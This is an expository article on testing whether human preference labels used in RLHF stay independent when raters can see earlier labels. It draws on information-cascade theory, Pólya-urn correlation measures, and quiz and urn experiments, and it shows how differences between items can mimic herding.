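# Testing whether human preference labels are independent when raters see earlier labels

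## Preference labels and how one rater comes to see another's

A preference label records which of two AI-written responses to a request a person thinks is better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and train on them, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They often ask several people to label the same item, because several opinions should be more informative than one if they are formed separately. If the second person could see the first person's choice and went along with it, the two labels may hold little more information than one. Laboratory experiments on sequential choice provide a test for this, which measures how strongly the first person's choice still predicts the choices of people much later in the sequence.

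### What raters do, and what happens to their labels

An item is what a rater judges, usually a prompt with two responses but sometimes a single response to grade for safety. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters labeled NVIDIA's public preference data. They rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines ranked overall helpfulness above correctness, and correctness above clarity. Raters could use a search engine but no AI tools.

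Raters grade responses for safety one at a time. *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents Chinese-language preference data built for the social media company Xiaohongshu. Annotators scored each response on several dimensions, including harmlessness, which covers discrimination, violent or pornographic content, privacy and encouragement of illegal acts. They then directly compared only the responses with equal scores.

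The labels then train a reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, write for two responses y₀ and y₁ as

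P(y₀ beats y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)))

So a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels highly probable under the formula. The formula does not include who labelled first or what each rater saw, so dependence between raters can affect the reward model unnoticed.

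Some developers want several labels per item to measure agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, has three annotators per example for this reason. After pilot rounds, its makers rewrote the instructions, and unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

Some studies combine several people's ratings to improve accuracy. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from AI responses for factual errors, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time. Five people who were each right 75.1% of the time on every sentence, with no influence on one another, would reach about 90% by majority. The raters worked alone, so copying probably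 doesn't explain the shortfall. More plausibly, some sentences are hard for nearly everybody, and the errors are concentrated in those sentences.

Another reason to ask several people is that they may legitimately differ. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, with plain error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those cases. They also note that the major public datasets either use a single annotator or collapse several labels into one. The question of independence arises only in the second case, and outsiders can't check it there because they see only the combined label.

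### Independence, herding and cascades

Two labels on an item are independent if, once the item is fixed, one rater's label tells nothing more about the other's. The words "once the item is fixed" matter a great deal. Take a response with a glaring error in it. Nearly every rater will mark it down, so anyone who learns the first rater's label can guess the second's. But the first label is only useful here because it reveals something about the item. Suppose one already knew the item share, meaning the proportion of raters who would choose a given label on this item if each judged it alone, and suppose it was 95%. Then the next rater has a 95% chance of choosing that label, whatever the previous one chose:

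P(next rater chooses A | item, earlier labels) = P(next rater chooses A | item)

A blind label is one that a rater gives without seeing anyone else's label on the same item. Blind labels should be independent unless the raters communicate in some other way.

Raters can also give similar labels without seeing each other's. In the NVIDIA data, raters from the vendor Scale AI tended to give firm judgements, near −2 or 2, while raters from Translated, another vendor, clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. Such training shifts the item share but leaves the labels independent.

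Herding means choosing a label because earlier raters chose it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that economists use the word in several senses. An information cascade is the extreme case, a run of choices in which people follow those before them even against their own evidence.

Their standard example also applies to raters. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol label the same pair in turn, and each can see the earlier labels. Raters who work like this form a chain. One response is better, and each rater's private impression is right 70% of the time. Ann follows her impression and picks response A. Bob can infer her impression from her label. If his own impression agrees, he picks A too; if it favours B, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he picks A and Carol's impression then favours B. She sees two labels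 for A, and knows that Ann's label reflects her own impression and that Bob's probably reflects his. The odds still favour A, by about 57 to 43, so she picks A. She would have picked A whatever her impression, so the fourth rater can't infer it from her label. The fourth rater faces the same problem Carol did, and so does everyone after.

With these numbers, a long chain settles on the worse response about a quarter of the time, and adding raters doesn't lower that rate. The majority vote of eleven blind raters with the same skill would be wrong about 8% of the time, and adding more would push that rate towards zero.

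The raters in the example get trapped because Carol sees what Ann and Bob chose but not what they noticed, not because anyone is lazy or dishonest. Real raters may also follow earlier labels for other reasons, such as finishing sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if later people could see earlier impressions as well as earlier choices, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. So it matters whether a pipeline passes on only the labels or also the reasons behind them.

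### Who sees what

Nobody outside the companies knows how common chains are in commercial labelling. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Published datasets are more informative. Their labelling arrangements differ considerably, and in several of them raters work separately.

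**Blind panels.** For the NVIDIA data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues required three to five "independent" annotators per sample. They don't say what the labelling interface hid, and they list Scale AI's moderated community discussion channels as a form of support for workers. Still, the natural reading is that raters worked blind. The published agreement between raters is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but we can't conclude from it that they worked blind. Before release, the team kept only the three labels on each item that agreed best, and dropped items where even those three were more than two points apart. They credit the high agreement partly to this filtering. Testing the data for herding would require the labels that the filter removed.

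**Review chains.** In a review chain, a second person checks the first person's labels. At Xiaohongshu, two annotators first label each prompt "double-blind" and must reach 90% agreement. A data delivery team then verifies 30% of the results, a data operations team verifies another 30%, and a research team validates the output. Wen and colleagues call these later stages "single-blind" without defining the term. It could mean that reviewers see the label but not who gave it. In any case, reviewers have to see a label to approve or reject it, and seeing it could sway them. To counter this, the team plants items with settled answers among the review tasks and lets later stages overturn labels that earlier ones approved, which in its view "incentivizes thorough independent assessment rather than simple agreement". This may well work, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often reviewers overturned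 labels, which is the number needed to judge it.

A quality check can lead to new labels that don't build on the earlier ones. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judge video, inspectors review the labels on 20% of each batch. If they find errors in more than 10% of that sample, the whole batch goes to a different annotator for "independent relabeling".

**Adjudication.** When the two blind annotators at Xiaohongshu disagree, they discuss the case and try to reach consensus using the written guidelines. Disputes they can't settle go to the data delivery team, then data operations, and finally the algorithm developers. Because people exchange reasons, the process is closer to the favourable version of Carol's problem, where she learns what Ann and Bob noticed. But the two labels that come out of such a discussion are one joint verdict, not two pieces of evidence. An easy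 remedy is to keep the labels from before the discussion. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI system should draw on a user's remembered preferences, reports its human validation from "independent, pre-adjudication judgments".

**Forum votes.** These make the longest chains, and the best-documented exposure to earlier choices. Stanford Human Preferences, which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang and colleagues compiled from Reddit, holds 385,000 comparisons between two comments on the same post. The comment with the higher score counts as preferred. Early comments collect votes just by being visible for longer, so the compilers use a pair only if the winner came later. (One line of the dataset card, last updated in March 2023, gives the rule backwards, but the definitions of the data fields make the intention clear.)

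That rule corrects for exposure but not for herding. If a late comment happens to get a few quick upvotes, everyone who arrives afterwards sees a higher score. The dataset's compilers acknowledge that Reddit scores are public and, citing Muchnik and colleagues (2013), that a high score makes further positive votes more likely. They write that their labels are therefore "not necessarily what we would get" from people who voted independently. They say it is unclear whether the effect on a user's preference lasts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses four of the dataset's domains, with the original labels.

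A much larger forum collection has no such warning. Wang, Lin and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, made about 15 million pairs from votes on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. Their account of how they built the pairs does not discuss what voters could see, but one of their checks gives weak evidence of herding. They sorted pairs by the gap in votes. Pairs with a gap of 11 or more did no better than pairs with a gap of one or two on a benchmark of human preferences (62.5% against 63.1%), did better on another benchmark (85.2% against 79.9%) and worse on a third (71.1% against 75.2%). If every vote were a separate judgement, a wide gap ought to mean a much more reliable label. Herding would weaken that relation, but so would other things, such as popular questions drawing more votes to every answer.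 The Reddit set's compilers did find that pairs with a twofold difference in score made better training data, but they measured this against other labels from the same forum, which any herding would also have shaped.

**Labels that an AI suggests.** The first label in a chain can come from an AI. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, in which reviewers see a candidate label from an AI judge, along with highlighted claims from the response. To keep reviewers from accepting the suggestion without thinking, the interface makes them pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve". The workflow is used to evaluate AI applications rather than to train them. Its three-week pilot included no controlled comparison, so it is unknown how much the forced choice helps. The human labels then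 determine which AI judges are considered reliable enough to use, so if reviewers lean towards what an AI judge suggested, AI judges will look more reliable than they are.

Two other projects use people to check AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, people accepted or rejected AI-written descriptions of 500 preference items, such as the task category. They accepted the category 96.2% of the time, but might have matched the AI less often if asked to name the category themselves. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses rules or an AI model to score candidate answers to legal questions, has an annotator check the resulting preference against a rubric, and keeps only the pairs on which the annotator and the machine agree. It is unclear from the description of this step whether the annotator sees the machine's preference before judging. If so, any deference would be undetectable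 in the published pairs, because only agreements were kept.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of exposure directly by giving raters ten forms of AI help with the same fact-checking task. Raters who saw the AI's explanation, confidence and label relied on the AI too much, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not.

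## The test: does the first choice still predict later ones?

Suppose a hundred similar items each went through a chain of ten raters. The first rater chose response A on 60 items, and the tenth rater also chose A on 45 of those (75%). The first rater chose B on the other 40, and the tenth rater chose A on 18 of those (45%). The tenth rater was therefore 30 percentage points more likely to choose A when the first rater had chosen it. If everyone had judged alone, this gap should have been close to zero, because the first label could not have influenced the tenth rater.

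Mori, Hino and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of non-self-correcting nature of information cascade*, turned this gap into a test for experiments in which people answer a question one after another. They assumed some copying and tested whether a chain of answers is self-correcting, meaning that its majority always ends up right, given enough people, however it began. An audit of raters also has to test whether the labels are independent at all. The same measurements bear on both questions, but the answers can differ.

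### Measuring the gap

Let P₁(t+1) be the probability that rater t+1 chooses a particular label when the first rater chose it, and P₀(t+1) the probability when the first rater did not. The first-to-later correlation is the difference between these two conditional probabilities:

C(t) = P₁(t+1) − P₀(t+1)

The tenth rater is rater t+1 with t = 9, so C(9) = 0.30 in the example. C(0) is always 1, since it compares the first label with itself. If every rater copied the first one, C(t) would stay at 1. If the items are alike and the raters are independent, C(t) is 0 from t = 1 on.

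Mori and colleagues also define it as a covariance divided by a variance. If X(t) is 1 when the t-th rater chooses the label and 0 otherwise, then

C(t) = Cov(X(1), X(t+1)) / Var(X(1))

Both definitions give the same number. When the first rater chooses the label with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two conditional probabilities. The variance of the first rater's choice is also p(1 − p), so dividing the covariance by it leaves only the gap. Without the division, the measure would be small whenever nearly all first raters chose the same label, even if later raters followed them closely.

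C(t) can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct, because swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged. In the experiments below, 1 stood for the correct answer, but for preference labels it can mean "response A is better". As chains grow very long, C(t) settles at a limit value, c. If c is above zero, the first choice still predicts later ones, however long the chain gets.

### Where a chain ends up

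Whether c is zero depends on how people react to the earlier choices they see. The response function, f(z), is the probability that the next person makes a particular choice, given the share z of earlier people who made it. It is flat if people ignore earlier choices and slopes upwards if they tend to copy them.

Picture f(z) on a graph together with the diagonal, the line on which f(z) = z. After t choices, the next one changes the share by an average of

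(f(z) − z) / (t + 1)

The share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below, so it can settle where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below. If the curve crosses only once, the share in every chain moves toward that crossing, whatever the first few people chose. The chain is self-correcting if the share choosing the right answer is above one half at that crossing.

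An S-shaped curve can cross three times. The middle crossing is unstable, because a share slightly above it tends to rise and a share slightly below it tends to fall. The chain ends at either the upper or the lower crossing, depending largely on chance in the early choices.

A chain of votes can settle on either a right or a wrong majority even when most people judge alone. *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2012) divides people into independents, who judge alone, and herders, who go by earlier votes. Suppose the independents are right 70% of the time and the herders always side with the majority so far. If half the people are herders, a chain with a right majority settles at 85% right answers (all the herders plus 70% of the independents), and a chain with a wrong majority settles at 35% (only 70% of the independents). If only 20% are herders, a wrong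 majority can't last, because the independents alone would bring the share of right answers to 56%. A wrong majority can last only when the share of herders is above 1 − 1/(2 × 0.7), or about 29%.

Milder herders copy in proportion to earlier choices. If 60% of earlier people chose A, they choose A with probability 60%. The response function is a straight line, and it crosses the diagonal only once unless everyone is a herder. Hisakado and Mori show that this copying slows a chain's convergence but leaves only one possible final share, the one the independents would have produced alone.

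How slowly C(t) fades depends on the slope of the response function at the crossing, which is conventionally written l. Near the crossing, each new choice closes on average a fraction (1 − l)/(t + 1) of the remaining distance. That fraction gets smaller as the chain grows, so the distance shrinks as a power of t and not exponentially. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, derive the general form

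C(t) ≈ c + c′ · t^(l−1)

where c′ is a constant and, if there are two stable crossings, l is the larger of their slopes. With a single crossing c is zero and only the fading part remains. It can fade very slowly. When l is 0.5, a chain must become four times as long for C(t) to halve, and when l is 0.7, about ten times as long.

With two possible endings, at shares z₊ and z₋, the limit value is

c = (z₊ − z₋) × (P(upper ending | first choice 1) − P(upper ending | first choice 0))

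In words, c is the distance between the endings multiplied by how much the first choice shifts the odds between them.

### Two chains worked through

Take raters who judge alone half the time and otherwise copy one earlier label picked at random. If s is the item share, the response function is 0.5s + 0.5z, a straight line of slope 0.5. For any straight line of slope b,

C(1) = b and C(t+1) = C(t) × (t + b) / (t + 1)

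The second formula holds because the first choice affects later ones only through the running share. Each new label carries only a fraction b of that influence, so adding it to the share dilutes the first choice's effect a little. With b = 0.5, C(t) for the second to fifth raters is 0.50, 0.375, 0.313 and 0.273. It falls to 0.18 by the eleventh rater and 0.06 by the hundred-and-first, and approaches zero as the chain grows. The share of labels settles at s, so if most raters would pick the better response when judging alone, most labels in a long chain will favor it too.

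The early labels are still not independent, even though the chain would eventually correct itself. The first five together estimate s about as precisely as 2.2 blind labels would, so a pipeline that collects five labels per item and counts them as five independent labels overcounts by more than a factor of two.

The other example is a cascade. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*, analyse a simple model that differs from the story of Ann, Bob and Carol in one detail. When Bob's impression contradicts Ann's label, he follows his impression instead of tossing a coin. His label therefore always matches his impression, so Ann's choice has no effect on it and C(1) = 0.

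If Ann was right, Bob agrees with her two times in three, and Carol then follows them both. When Bob disagrees with Ann, Carol relies on her own impression. Carol is therefore right 8 times in 9 if Ann was right, but only 4 times in 9 if Ann was wrong. The difference is C(2) = 4/9, or 0.444, and C(t) then falls only slightly, to its limit of c = 0.4. Overall, 80% of long chains end on the right answer, including 93% of those whose first person was right and 53% of those whose first person was wrong.

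Checking only whether second raters agree with first raters would reveal no problem here. Bob's result depends entirely on how he breaks a tie. If he tossed a coin, as in the original story, C(1) would be 0.5.

### Two ways to summarise the curve

In real data C(t) jumps about, because each point compares two groups of perhaps a few dozen chains. Mori and colleagues therefore use two summaries that pool all the points. One is the average height of the curve:

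τ(t)/t = (C(0) + C(1) + … + C(t−1)) / t

As t grows, this average approaches c, and it is much steadier than any single C(t). The other summary describes the curve's shape:

ξ(t)/t = √( Σ C(s)·(s/t)² / Σ C(s) ), with both sums running from s = 0 to t − 1

The ratio ξ(t)/t measures how far along the chain the correlation typically sits, as a fraction of the chain's length. If C(t) levels off above zero, the correlation is spread evenly along the chain. The average squared position on a line from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so ξ(t)/t approaches √(1/3), or about 0.577. *Finite-size scaling analysis of binary stochastic processes* (Mori and Hisakado, 2014) derives the limits when C(t) falls to zero instead. If C(t) decays as t^(l−1), the limit is √(l/(l+2)), which is 0.447 for l = 0.5. If C(t) decays exponentially, as it does when people look only at the last few choices, the limit is zero.

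The size of c cancels out of ξ(t)/t, so a limit value of 0.02 gives the same 0.577 as a limit value of 0.4. Slow fading is also hard to tell from no fading, since l = 0.9 gives 0.557. The summaries for the two worked chains are as follows.

| Labels in the chain | Straight line: τ(t)/t | Straight line: ξ(t)/t | Simple cascade: τ(t)/t | Simple cascade: ξ(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
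| 20 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

At five labels, τ(t)/t is slightly higher for the self-correcting chain than for the cascade, because the second rater's C(1) is 0.5 in the self-correcting chain and zero in the cascade. The two chains look quite different by 60 labels, which is roughly the length of the chains in the experiments.

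### The quiz

*Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012) reports the quiz data, collected at Hokkaido University. The 120 students were split into groups of 57 and 63, and both groups answered the same 120 two-choice general-knowledge questions. An earlier round of the quiz had asked whether a rhinoceros or a giraffe has a horn at birth (the giraffe does). Each student first answered alone, then saw how many people in the group had already chosen each option, and answered again. Each correct answer earned a fixed two yen. The students then answered a third time, under a payoff that penalised following the majority. The second answers form 240 chains of about 60 people.

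Seeing the totals led to more chains with very high or very low accuracy. When people answered alone, at least 95% of the group was right on 3 of the 240 chains, and fewer than 15% were right on another 3. When people could see the totals, the number of such chains rose to 69 and 38, respectively.

For the correlation test, Mori and colleagues sorted chains by the share of people who had been right when answering alone. In the hardest group this blind accuracy was between 45% and 55%, and the other three groups centred on 60%, 70% and 80%. Grouping questions of similar difficulty reduces how much differences between questions contribute to C(t). On the hard questions C(t) stayed above zero and ξ(t)/t reached about 0.577. The estimates of c were 0.297 for the 50% group and 0.26 for the 60% group, but their error bars are too narrow to trust. On the easier questions C(t) fell towards zero.

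The final majorities are consistent with this pattern. In the 50% group, 18 of 38 chains ended with a wrong majority, as did 7 of 52 in the 60% group. No chains in the 70% or 80% groups did.

Some of the details call for caution. For the easier questions, the team fitted a curve that had to end at zero, so the fit is no evidence that c is zero there. The two summaries also give different estimates of how fast the correlation faded. ξ(t)/t was about 0.5, which implies l of about 0.7, whereas the curves fitted to τ(t)/t gave 0.43 and 0.35. Halving C(t) takes a chain ten times as long if l is 0.7, but only about three times as long if l is 0.35, though Mori and colleagues call the difference slight.

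The conclusion about the 60% group is less certain than the one about the 50% group. In a 2012 analysis of the same data, Mori and colleagues estimated the response function directly, assuming that some people know the answer and everyone else guesses when alone. When earlier answers were almost evenly split, a 10-point increase in the majority's share made people who didn't know the answer about 20 points more likely to choose the majority's answer. With a response that steep, a second ending appears once 86% of people don't know the answer, which corresponds to a blind accuracy of 57%. In the 60% group, an average of 78% didn't know, so most of its chains should correct themselves. Mori and colleagues warned that the threshold was imprecise, but their result still conflicts with the limit value of 0.26 that the other method gives for this group.

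Slow fading could reconcile the two. In *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, Nakayama and Mori (2020) studied chains near the boundary between those with one possible ending and those with two. ("Pólya urn" is the mathematical name for this kind of chain, after a model in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.) They solve a symmetrical case, in which C(t) fades with the square root of the logarithm of t exactly at the boundary. Their formula gives a C(t) of about 0.57 after 60 people and 0.36 after a million, although its limit is zero. In chains of 60, a positive and apparently steady C(t) can therefore mean either that the first choice has a permanent effect or that the chain is close to the boundary.

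The quiz team also discarded questions that didn't fit their model well, including every chain on which fewer than 45% of people had answered correctly on their own. That left 167 of the 240. This was reasonable because they wanted to study people who guess evenly when they don't know the answer. But following the crowd does the most harm on questions that mislead most people, and a labelling pipeline can't leave those questions out.

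### The urn task

Experimenters don't control what people know in the quiz. In the urn task, they give each person a clue of known accuracy. Hino and colleagues ran this task at Kitasato University with 307 students. A computer picked one of two urns at random. For an accuracy of 5/9, one urn held five A balls and four B balls, and the other held four A and five B. Each student saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and how many people had already guessed each urn, then guessed which urn the computer had picked. A correct guess earned 5 or 10 yen. The experiment had 200 chains each at accuracies of 5/9, 6/9 and 7/9, and 400 at 8/9, with average lengths between 54 and 63.

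Over the first 15 or so people in a chain, the students relied increasingly on the totals and less on their own ball, after which the balance was stable. A student's guess had a correlation of about 0.3 with the ball and about 0.6 with the earlier guesses.

With the weaker clues, 5/9 and 6/9, C(t) stayed around 0.25. The simple cascade model gives 0.49 and 0.40, so people relied on their own clues more than in the model. With clues of 7/9 and 8/9, C(t) fell to small values, but the team could not tell from these chains alone whether it was converging to zero. The model is wrong there too, since its limit is above zero for any clue that can be wrong.

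Hino and colleagues estimated the response function using data from everyone after the fifteenth person, then used it to calculate C(t) for chains of up to a million people. At 5/9, the curve crossed the diagonal three times and C(t) levelled off above zero. At 8/9, it crossed once and C(t) fell slowly to zero. At 7/9, it also seemed to cross once, but it ran so close to the diagonal that C(t) was still above zero after a million people. The researchers inferred from the slope of C(t) that its limit was zero.

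At 6/9 the curve appeared just to touch the diagonal. C(t) then approaches its limit only as fast as 1/ln(t), and Hino and colleagues write that it is hard to say whether the limit is positive. Their abstract nevertheless lists 6/9 among the cases where c is above zero, as Mori and colleagues had concluded earlier from the same chains. The discussion in the fuller paper is the better guide. The evidence supports a lasting effect at 5/9, leaves 6/9 open, and makes self-correction likely at 7/9 and 8/9. Even at 8/9, Hino and colleagues estimate that they would need 1,600 chains, four times as many as they had, to be sure that the curve crosses the diagonal only once.

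### Do cascades correct themselves?

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, the economists Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) used much the same task and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They ran 322 chains of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, gave them clues that were right 5/9 or 6/9 of the time, and paid a dollar for each right answer and ten cents for each wrong one. They counted a cascade as started once one urn led by two informative guesses.

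In their working paper, Goeree and colleagues report that only 25 of the 322 chains contained a cascade that formed and then lasted to the end. In all the others, at least one person went against the run. In 84% of those breaks, the person had drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so later people could learn something about the urn from the break. The cascade usually formed again on the same side. But wrong cascades that broke were replaced by right ones just over 21% of the time, while right ones were replaced by wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Of the reversals, 63% were from wrong to right, even though there were many more right cascades to reverse from.

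Their theory explains why this could continue until everyone is right. It assumes that people make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Earlier choices therefore never completely predict the next one, so each choice adds a little information and the group's belief converges on the truth. This convergence is a theorem about the model, and the actual chains stop at 40 people.

Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) gave two reasons why the results of their earlier quiz study, *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, differed so much from those of the urn task. First, people who don't know a quiz answer have no information of their own to set against the crowd, while everyone in the urn task has a ball as evidence. Second, the quiz showed only totals, but the students in California saw every guess in order. Someone who sees ten guesses for A followed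 by two for B can suspect that the last two people knew something, but someone who sees only a total of ten to two has no such clue.

The later urn experiment weakens the first explanation, because Hino and colleagues gave every student a ball and still found a lasting effect at 5/9. They also showed only totals, so the second explanation remains possible, but neither team varied that feature alone.

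The two sets of results are more alike than the titles suggest. In the Californian chains of 40 people with 5/9 clues, of the cascades that broke, 11.0% of the wrong ones became right and 6.4% of the right ones became wrong. With 6/9 clues, the figures were 20.0% and 1.3%. Correction was therefore weakest with the 5/9 clues, the same clues with which the Japanese team found that the first choice still mattered. Both experiments suggest that chains are most likely to stay wrong when each person knows little.

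The remaining disagreement is about chains longer than any in these experiments. Hino and colleagues assume that the thousandth person would react to a 60% majority exactly as the fortieth did. If people trust a majority of a thousand more than a majority of forty, wrong endings could become even harder to escape. If they discount it because they suspect everyone of copying, wrong endings could disappear. The model in Goeree and colleagues depends on people continuing to interpret the sequence sensibly, however long it gets. Neither assumption is obviously right for raters. A Reddit score is a total, like the counts in the quiz, while a reviewer who sees each earlier label in turn is in a position closer to that of the Californian students.

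### What a limit of zero leaves open

A positive c shows that a chain is not self-correcting, but Mori and colleagues stress that a c of zero doesn't prove the chain corrects itself. Chains can still go wrong in at least two ways even when C(t) falls to zero.

The response function might cross the diagonal only once, but below one half. Suppose only 30% of raters would spot the better response on their own, perhaps because the worse one is longer and more confident, and raters sometimes copy earlier labels in proportion to how often each appears. Every chain then settles at 30% right. The first choice has no lasting effect, so c is zero, but the majority is always wrong. Herding doesn't cause this error, since most blind raters would also choose the worse response.

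Alternatively, there may be two possible endings, with something other than the first choice deciding between them. The second factor in the formula for c is then zero. For example, if an interface hid the first label from everyone but showed all the later ones, C(t) would be zero throughout, yet the second and third raters could still set off a cascade. Mori and Hisakado call it natural to assume that the first choice affects which ending a chain reaches. That is a natural assumption in a laboratory, where everyone sees all the choices, but in a labelling pipeline it depends on which labels the software shows.

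A more direct check is to count the crossings of the response function, or to see whether the final shares still differ from chain to chain as chains get longer. Hino and colleagues did both. The spread of final shares agreed with the correlation test, levelling off above zero at 5/9 and 6/9 and shrinking at 7/9 and 8/9. The spread can reveal two possible endings regardless of what determined which one a chain reached, but they note that nobody knows how to calculate proper error bars for it.

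An audit of raters therefore has to distinguish three hypotheses. If the labels are independent, C(t) is zero for every rater after the first once the items are alike. If the labels are dependent but self-correcting, C(t) starts above zero and falls toward zero, perhaps over hundreds of labels. If the chain never corrects itself, C(t) normally levels off above zero, although it can be zero for the second rater, as it was for Bob.

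Chains of three to five labels, the usual length when companies want several opinions, can show that labels are not independent if there are enough items. They can't show whether the dependence would eventually fade (see the figures for five labels in the table). This matters little for a pipeline that stops at five labels, because the dependence among those five determines how useful they are. The limit value matters for forum votes, where hundreds of people may see the score before they add to it.

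## Separating herding from differences between items

Suppose raters label 1,000 pairs of responses without seeing each other's labels. On half of the pairs, 90% of raters would choose response A, and on the other half only 10% would. The first rater chooses A on about 500 pairs, and about 450 of those come from the half where most raters prefer A. The tenth rater therefore chooses A on 82% of the pairs where the first rater did (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on 18% of the others. C(9) is 0.64 (0.82 − 0.18), more than twice the limit value from the hardest quiz questions, even though no rater has seen anyone else's label.

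The gap is just as large for the second rater and for the thousandth. The first label reveals which kind of pair this is, and the pair stays the same however many people judge it. If p is the item share and m is its mean across items, blind raters produce

C(t) = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) for every t from 1 on

Two blind labels of the same item are independent once the item is fixed, so their covariance comes only from variation in the item share p and equals Var(p). Each label has variance m(1 − m), so the correlation between the two labels is Var(p) / (m(1 − m)). In the example, this is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If item shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3.

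Both published criteria then indicate that the chain never corrects itself. With evenly spread shares, τ(t)/t approaches 1/3 instead of zero, and ξ(t)/t approaches 0.577, the value that is supposed to signal a permanent effect. At 60 labels, the two ratios are 0.34 and 0.56, close to the 0.41 and 0.57 of the simple cascade.

The more direct checks also fail to separate herding from differences between items. Even without herding, the spread of final shares levels off above zero because the items have different underlying shares, and the response function can be S-shaped. In the 90/10 example, suppose six of the first ten raters chose A. The pair almost certainly belongs to the half where A is popular, so the next rater chooses A with probability 0.89. If only four of the ten chose A, the probability is 0.11. An analyst who pooled the pairs would see what looks like a strong reaction to a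 small majority, and would find two stable outcomes.

Researchers who study how diseases and behaviours spread know this problem well. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026) traces it to averaging over properties that nobody measured, such as the ventilation of a building or the norms of a neighbourhood. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Landry, 2026) calls the result "emergent complexity", meaning that a mixture of simple processes looks like one complicated process.

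When blind raters are interchangeable, C(t) equals the chance-corrected agreement that quality teams report. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, give the general formula for such measures as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For two blind raters, agreement exceeds chance by 2Var(p), and the most it could exceed chance is 2m(1 − m), so the ratio is C(t). If each response is equally likely to carry the name A, m is one half and C(t) is twice the agreement rate minus one. Blind raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a C(t) of 0.5, and those who agree on 90% have a C(t) of 0.8. The raw test therefore suggests herding more strongly when the items are clearer and the raters more careful, even when no rater sees earlier labels.

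### Copying and blind judgement can produce identical data

The order of the labels sometimes reveals copying, but in at least one case, copying and differences between items predict exactly the same data.

A Pólya urn in its original form starts with R red balls and B blue balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Hino and colleagues note that the correlation between the first draw and any later one is 1/(R + B + 1), so it doesn't shrink as more balls are drawn.

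Now start with one ball of each colour and let the colours stand for labels. After t labels, the next rater copies a randomly chosen earlier label with probability t/(t + 2) and otherwise tosses a coin. The second rater copies a third of the time, the third rater half the time and the tenth rater 82% of the time. These raters have no opinions about the items at all. The chance that three of them choose A, A and B in that order is

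1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Blind raters who never copy produce the same probabilities when the items' shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance of A, A, B is then the average of p²(1 − p), which is also 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A have the same probability in both cases too. The match holds for chains of any length and for other starting numbers, provided the item shares follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the even spread.

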